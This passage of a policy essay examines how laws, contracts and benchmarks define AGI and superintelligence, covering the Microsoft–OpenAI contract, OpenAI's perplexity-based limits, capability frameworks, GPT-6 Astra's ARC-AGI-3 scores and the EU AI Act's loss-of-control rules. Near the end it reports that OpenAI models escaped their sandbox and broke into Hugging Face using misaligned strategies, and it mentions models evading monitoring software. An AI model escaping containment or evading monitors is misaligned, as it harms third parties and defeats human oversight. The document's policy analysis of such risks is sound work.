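The main duties in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, who would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme. Companies would not have to decide whether they had built superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence so that the government knows what kind of danger to look for. A law written this way can address a distant danger without making a company's duties depend on a vague word. However, the compute threshold would have excluded most of Anthropic's 2026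 models unless the government updated it.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

The most consequential use of the term AGI in a legal document has been in a private contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the original agreement, OpenAI's board decided when the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover that technology. The board could therefore have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from the company's most valuable work by declaring that it had achieved AGI.

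The companies reportedly added a $100 billion test later, which Aguirre's essay describes as revenue and others describe as profit. A company can take in $100 billion and still lose money, so a profit test could be met years later than a revenue test. Either test measures OpenAI's business as much as its software. For example, a rise in electricity prices could delay AGI under the profit test even if the models were just as intelligent.

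In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

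The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a maximum total. Declaring AGI therefore no longer has its main financial effect under the contract, which removes most of the exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such a declaration would have no immediate consequences. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried using a board decision, a sum of money and an expert panel to determine when AGI had been reached, and eventually settled on a date instead. A legislature that wanted to attach penalties to AGI would face the same difficulty, and the companies it regulated would not have agreed to the definition.

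| Text | Term | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2026, section 1535 | AGI | None given | A committee studies it and reports to Congress |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Autonomous, at least equal to people in most domains, and able to modify itself | Guides government testing; compute determines who must take part |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | AGI | Declaration by OpenAI, verified by experts | Would have ended revenue sharing; replaced by a date in April 2026 |
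| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | None in law; calls for a prohibition |

### Calls for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

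The requirement for public support is a much stronger version of LawAI's democratic argument that people should be able to discuss the laboratories' goals. The signatories want to stop the work unless the public agrees to it. The statement does not specify who would measure scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough. Petitions normally omit such details, but a law would have to specify both, and it would also need a way to recognise dangerous development before it had produced a superintelligence.

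Governments have also started using the word. President Trump used it at the United Nations in September 2026. That month, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A speech doesn't create a legal category, but the warning about science fiction is somewhat less persuasive when an American president uses the term in front of other governments.

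OpenAI had also been using the term "superintelligence" in policy debates. Fortune (2026) describes a 13-page paper from that April in which the company proposed rethinking taxes and the length of the working day to prepare for superintelligence. Critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". They had a point, because a company can discuss the future economy at length without accepting any limit on what it builds next.

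### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI proposed limits in its essay of 30 November 2026. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a considerable change from the 2023 statement. OpenAI presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

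The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model repeatedly estimates the probability of each possible next token. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen and calculate its average error, or loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e^L$, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

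In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous body of data. Surprising new abilities tend to appear when this prediction improves, so he thinks perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence.

When OpenAI tested its models on its own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

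Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's plan for using these numbers. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current safety checks to become less reliable as perplexity falls.

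Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it accounts for gains in efficiency. A model that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute would avoid a compute limit but not a perplexity limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as one of several measures and quotes a commentator who thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of AI's recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

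Comparing laboratories is harder. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Researchers can correct this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also need a common test text. Other companies cannot use OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI published it, they could train their models on it and score well without making the models more intelligent.

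Kaplan's reply on 4 December included Anthropic's loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but doubts it would work as a limit, for three reasons. First, it misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Second, developers could easily game it. Third, it would encourage them to shift effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, where they could improve a model without approaching the limit. Pachocki's post supports the first objection, since he acknowledges there that letting a model reason before it answers does not reduce its perplexity.

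Perplexity also does not show how far AI exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years, even when they were much worse at most other work. Regulators would therefore have to find out what models could do at each level of perplexity and set a limit based on that. Kaplan has the narrower aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. A regulator could investigate this by examining how a laboratory develops its models, without first deciding how intelligent they are.

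OpenAI's essay doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty, as Constantin points out. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is too dismissive of Pachocki's plan to tie the first limit to a concrete advance in monitoring. But the laboratories would have to agree on the number and the milestone themselves, and a company that later found the limit inconvenient could abandon it unless a government had made it law.

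## Is today's general-purpose AI already AGI?

Researchers need a measure that compares models with people to judge whether today's models are already AGI. Perplexity doesn't provide this comparison because no perplexity score marks human ability. Four frameworks attempt it in different ways, and their results for the same model can differ.

### A generality score for the AI Act

The AI Act requires a general-purpose AI model to be competent at a wide range of tasks but gives no way to test this, and the Commission's compute threshold only approximates that competence. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model's abilities directly. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

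Earlier attempts to count tasks ran into the problem that the total depends on who writes the list. Burden and colleagues count kinds of thinking instead. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence that psychologists derived from decades of test results. It places general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities below those. An adaptation for AI lists 14 abilities, of which Burden and colleagues keep four:

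- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression, in words or another medium
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from a few examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out memory, planning, navigation and social interaction, among others, and accept that someone else could defend a different choice.

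A language model then uses a written rubric to rate how much of each ability every test question requires. For example, a simple sum hidden in three pages of irrelevant detail would rate high on attention and low on arithmetic. The resulting collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks.

The model then answers the questions, and the researchers plot its success rate against how much the questions demand of one ability at a time. When they measure reasoning at level 3, for example, they discard any question that demands more than level 3 of another ability, so that a model does not fail a reasoning question because it could not follow the text. A model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. These profiles also predict results on new questions fairly well. Given one question that a model will answer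 correctly and one that it won't, the method rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly at least 85% of the time.

Finally, the four scores have to become one. An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, while geometric and harmonic means penalise a weak ability more. The choice barely affected the 15 language models that Burden and colleagues tried, because none was very uneven across the four abilities. The pass mark mattered much more:

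| Model | Generality score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but they suggest that 4.0 matches what experts intuitively regard as general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, although by their own figures it scores just below 4.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo falls below every threshold they consider realistic, even though GPT-3.5 powered the original ChatGPT, the product Parliament was considering when it wrote rules for models.

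The scores also do not match training compute. The large Llama model is about the size of the 400-billion-parameter example that would fall into the Act's stricter tier, yet at 4.0 it would not even count as general-purpose. A 14-billion-parameter model would count because it learned from the outputs of a much better model.

Burden and colleagues want the levels to reflect how many people could solve a question, so that only one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Confirming the higher levels directly would take about 100,000 volunteers, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating. If the levels did match this rule, a pass mark of 4.0 would be a very demanding reading of "competently", because a model would have to solve half the problems that only one person in 10,000 could solve.

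### Three tests for AGI

To place a system in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grid, an assessor would give a range of non-physical tasks to the system and to people with the relevant skills, then find the system's percentile on each. The tasks should include learning new skills. A system that reaches the median on most of the tasks is "Competent AGI", even if it is superhuman at some. The framework doesn't include a set of tests, so two assessors could pick different tasks and reach different verdicts. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises the "superhuman" row as too abstract to measure in practice.

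In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI more specifically, as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Like Burden and colleagues, they start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but they keep ten abilities and give each 10% of the total score. An AI scores 100% if it can do everything on their list.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
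|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

People can do the grading by hand with whatever tests are available. To check memory retrieval, a grader might ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought there, so a system that describes his strategy is making it up. Both models scored none of the four points available for avoiding such inventions. To check whether a system stores new memories, the grader shows it a film and asks about the plot the following weekend.

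GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on storage because a model's weights stop changing when its training ends. What a user tells the model stays in the context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Developers have made context windows large enough for a model to work with an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that conceals a weakness. They argue that it is expensive and fails on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience.

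In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving ten abilities equal weight, doubting that a system unable to retain new information can be generally intelligent, however well it scores for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a system can score highly while lacking one ability entirely. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They write that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. Scoring 100% also requires mastering every part of the test, so many real graduates would fall short.

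Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to write the five levels on each of the OECD's nine scales. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving web pages. The OECD rates AI using test results where they exist and expert judgement where they don't. Test results are often missing for creativity and social interaction. The OECD settled its first ratings in November 2024. It suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible standard for AGI, and Hobbs and colleagues used that standard.

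The OECD rates the state of the art on each scale, whichever kind of AI achieves it. The rating for language could be based on a language model, and the rating for manipulation on a warehouse robot. AI could therefore be rated 5 on all nine scales without any single system being AGI.

| Framework | What it compares | Standard for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues | Four abilities, by the difficulty of the questions a model can answer | None; it identifies general-purpose models |
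| *Levels of AGI* | Performance against skilled adults on non-physical tasks | At least the median on most tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | 100% |
| OECD | The best AI of any kind, on nine scales | Level 5 on all nine, as a possibility |

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It can do a wide range of tasks, including writing reports, translating, programming and answering questions about photographs. It passes the Commission's indicative test because it generates text and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP.

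The model scores 4.6 for attention, 5.0 for comprehension and expression, 4.3 for learning and abstraction, and 5.1 for reasoning, the four abilities that Burden and colleagues chose. The arithmetic mean is 4.75 and the harmonic mean is 4.73. With a threshold of 4.0, the model passes on either average, and it would also pass if the rule required 4.0 in every ability.

Today's general-purpose AI scores 73% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so it is not AGI. It gets all 10 points for knowledge, for reading and writing, and for mathematics, 9 for reasoning, 8 for hearing, 7 each for working memory, retrieval and vision, and 5 for speed. It gets none for memory storage because it can't store new memories, so a user who teaches it her firm's invoice format on Monday has to teach it again on Tuesday.

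The model probably beats the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, which would make it Competent AGI under the *Levels of AGI* framework. But an assessor who treats learning new skills as essential, and not as one task among many, would rate it lower. It fails on the OECD's scales because it has no body and cannot do physical tasks such as picking up a cup.

The invented model passes the European test but fails the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, mainly because of memory, which is one of the ten abilities that Burden and colleagues left out. Their learning category covers generalising from examples within a task, and a model can do that well but forget everything afterwards. Leaving out memory makes sense for the AI Act, because forgetting between tasks doesn't reduce the number of unforeseeable uses a model has.

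### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is now famous as an early general-purpose machine.

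In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's more recent version of the argument. A language model is trained only to predict the next word, but doing this well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. A language model's verbal and reasoning abilities have no clean separation, unlike those of people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still be able to play chess or compose music.

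This is a good argument that language models are general. Agüera y Arcas deliberately leaves capability level aside because he regards it as independent of generality. But under this definition, AGI means almost the same as general-purpose AI, and GPT-3.5 would qualify. People who use AGI to mean a machine that can replace an expert would need another term for it.

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, went further, declaring in a comment in *Nature* that the problem of creating AGI was solved. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or expertise in every subject, because no human has either. That is a good reply to critics who demand flawless machines, but a weaker one to the complaint about memory, because almost every healthy adult can remember what happened last week.

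The most prominent claims that AGI had arrived followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a more careful version from the same briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that it had begun. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer tied to the contract with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). In another interview he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

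Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that weekend that AGI had arrived. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies use, so he benefits when people believe this. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but he did not mention that standard in September, according to Fortune (2026). The analyst Gil Luria told the magazine that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was hypothetical until somebody saw it done by an agent, or by one person with an AI model.

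At least one organisation applied a definition it had already published. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra reaches the first of four stages in a scheme the consultancy set out 13 months earlier. Forrester deserves some credit for keeping its definition fixed while the technology improved, but it sells a report on the subject, and "barely competent" is a lower standard than most people have in mind for AGI.

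AGI could have arrived even though experts still disagree so much about it. Huxiu's article argues that this disagreement rules it out, but two people can agree on everything the invented model Astra does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which is associated with the field's main conference and journal, checked the claims against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition or threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

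The proposals vary widely. Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The Wozniak coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder, requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

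Astra's available results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It is hard to tell from these scores whether Astra is AGI, because most people would fail nearly all of FrontierMath, and a median adult might also do worse than Astra at a command line.

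The society also distinguishes Astra from related models. A more capable model inside OpenAI produced the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra then formalised and checked it. A claim that one system is AGI has to depend on what that system can do, and the proof, though evidence of what AI can do, is not evidence that Astra could have produced it.

One of the listed tests came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They set ten tasks and treated success on eight as strong evidence of generality. An ordinary person could do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game, but almost no one could do others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A system could therefore fail the test and still match a well-educated adult, the standard Marcus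 endorsed as one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The result that most impressed people came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of François Chollet's puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

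The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and the text it sees. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. As the game proceeds, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

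| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra solved nearly everything even at the lowest settings. The games and the model were the same, which suggests that Astra's main problem in the standard version was losing track of its own work between moves.

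OpenAI had been making this point since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared the harnesses on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game under official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. When Astra came out, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web criticised the company for relying on that number.

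Which score is fairer depends on what the comparison is for. The adapter puts Astra in a position more like a human player's, since a person does not forget her reasoning after every move. Astra with the adapter is also closer to what customers buy, which is why Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and it shows how well a model decides for itself what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

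Both results were far better than those from earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the games, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world usually lacks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the model was a genuine advance, but expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

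### Learning, efficiency and originality

Astra invented a compact, algebra-like notation for the positions of objects and the order of moves in the ARC games. Huxiu's article criticizes it for discarding the notation after each task, so that nothing it works out in one game helps it with the next. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for the same weakness.

Developers can reduce the problem by saving a model's notes and giving them back to it later. For many jobs that will be enough. But notes are an imperfect substitute for memory, because reading about a skill is different from having practised it. A clerk who has processed invoices for a year is faster and makes fewer mistakes than in her first week. A model with fixed weights processes its ten-thousandth invoice with the same ability it had on its first, plus whatever its notes contain. This limitation disqualifies it from being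 AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and that of the DeepMind Institute's directors, but not under OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI only by results.

The objection about efficiency has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is about how much experience a system needs in a new situation, and Astra did very well on this. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

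The other part is the resources a system uses before and during its work. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple queries. Each of Astra's runs with the adapter cost about $17,000 to $23,500. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimated that the energy the brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

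Bach's standard, however, would require superhuman learning, because he describes a system that has read far less than people have and learns much better. A fairer requirement is ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement in one set of games, if efficiency means the number of actions.

Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He told Musser that it still lacks a creative spark. This argument against AGI is weaker than it sounds, because Goertzel is an expert and most definitions require only the ability of an ordinary or well-educated adult. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different model, also went beyond anything a person had managed. The objection is stronger outside mathematics, where there is no comparable evidence that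 AI has produced an original theory of history or a new style of painting that people value.

Reliability may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. According to Huxiu's article, Astra working alone can complete tasks that would take 12 hours about half the time, but for it to succeed four times out of five, the tasks must be as short as 70 minutes. The article also describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without checking, and lost $62,000 in four months. A single shop proves little, and many human owners also lose money in their first year. But most employers need much better than four successes in five, so general-purpose AI was probably still some way from meeting OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

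### The tests have fallen behind

Laboratories have released stronger models since September, so Astra's results understate what AI could do by December 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index tracks progress well, but no score on it is defined as human-level.

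The frameworks that have such a mark, or could acquire one, describe much older AI. The most capable model in Burden and colleagues' study was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The OECD's published ratings date from November 2024. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When they published those scores in October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and checking that forecast properly would require testing newer models.

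Some of the missing work would be easy. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tasks so that anyone could grade them, and testing the ability on which both models scored zero takes little equipment. A grader could show Astra or one of its successors a film, start a new conversation a week later, and ask what happened in it. The grader would also have to decide whether notes saved by other software count as the model's memory, the same choice that separates 62.7% from 99.9%.

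## Do rules for general-purpose AI reach the dangers of AGI?

OpenAI's duties in the EU for GPT-6 Astra do not depend on whether Astra is AGI. Article 3(63) of the AI Act sets no upper limit on a model's abilities, so a machine that met every definition of AGI would very probably still contain a general-purpose AI model, and its developer would almost certainly face the stricter rules for systemic risk. People who want the law to name AGI therefore have to show that the existing rules miss something. The main possible gaps are models that a company uses only internally, dangerous models trained with too little compute to reach a threshold, and agents.

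### What developers must do about loss of control

The Act already mentions most of the dangers that people associate with AGI. The systemic risks listed in its Recital 110 include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI might pursue something its developers did not want. They also include models copying themselves or training other models. According to the recital, a model's autonomy and access to tools affect the risk, which can arise at any point in the model's life.

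A recital only explains the law, but the Code of Practice turns this one into specific tasks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers in the stricter tier must always assess under the Code. One is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

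The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this part of the Code. A company that signs the Code has to write scenarios of how people might lose control of its model, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must include open-ended ones for finding unexpected behaviour. The company also defines risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For example, it might set one tier for a model that can work unsupervised for a day and a higher one for a model that can evade the software monitoring it. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities, and the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

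The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If necessary, it must also keep the model off the market or withdraw it.

The Code also covers AI self-improvement. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025), notes that the Code names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Before releasing a model, a signatory must tell the AI Office how it has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This gives the EU some of the information it would need to pursue Kaplan's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight.

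The rules are weaker on how much risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own risk tiers and has to justify them, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but the Code has no fixed limit like Aguirre's compute cap. A law that named AGI would leave officials with the same problem, because they would still have to decide what evidence shows that people can control it.

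### Models that a company keeps to itself

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, acting outside their developer's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. According to the company's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role", so the model most responsible was not for sale.

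OpenAI had some warning of the breach. In late May, it saw models escaping their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Under the Code, a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety procedures if it suggests the risks are unacceptable. The EU had a suitable rule, but it may not have applied to this model.

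Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model without releasing it to customers. It often comes before a release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally six months before the public did, and cites an estimate from early 2026 that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. If a company uses such a model to build its successor, some of the most serious risks could arise before any customer has access.

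The legal argument against covering internal models starts with the research exclusion in Article 3(63). Article 2 also applies the Act to companies that place an AI system on the market or put it "into service", which includes using the system themselves, but for general-purpose AI models it mentions only placing them on the market. Article 2(8) adds a general exemption for research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that lawmakers had a finished product in mind and left a structural gap for models still in development.

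Pistillo's main argument for coverage is that a model can do little useful work in a company without tools, permissions and access to the company's files, and adding these turns it into an AI system. When employees start using that system, the company has put it into service. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market when the company that developed it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, if a laboratory gives its engineers in Europe a coding agent based on an unreleased model, the research exclusion ends on the day they start using it for work, even if the public never gets access.

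He also considers a broader reading, on which a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But the reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between the two phrases in Article 2. A better argument is that if internal models were excluded, the Act would, oddly, apply to a company's internal system if it ran on a narrow, fairly weak model, but not if it ran on the company's most capable model.

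A weakness in the argument from Recital 97 is that a recital cannot override a law's articles, as Pistillo notes when discussing another part of the Act. EU courts use recitals only to interpret the law. A company could reply that Article 3(63) contains the exclusion and Article 2 omits internal use of models, so a recital cannot fill the gap. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether Recital 97 clarifies those articles or contradicts them.

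A laboratory might also claim the exemption in Article 2(6), which covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. To separate the two, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up a production process as product research. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study that fault would be scientific research, while finding a cheaper way to train the next commercial model would not.

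Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and its purpose is purely scientific. It is also hard to know in advance which discoveries will end up in a product. But a model that a company uses for both basic research and product development would not meet the "sole purpose" requirement.

The gap is smaller for models that a company intends to sell, because its safety work has to start before release. Developers in the stricter tier must evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. Under the Code, they should also assess risks throughout development. The main uncertainty is about models that stay inside the company, or that cause harm before it has decided whether to release them.

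How this applies to the July incident depends on what OpenAI was doing with its research model. If the company had only tested it, Article 2(8) would be a strong defence. If employees were already using it for their work, Pistillo's argument would be stronger, provided there was a link to the EU, such as European staff with access to the system or use of its output in the EU. Harm to a European company might not be enough, because it is doubtful whether the victim of a cyberattack "uses" the attacker's output.

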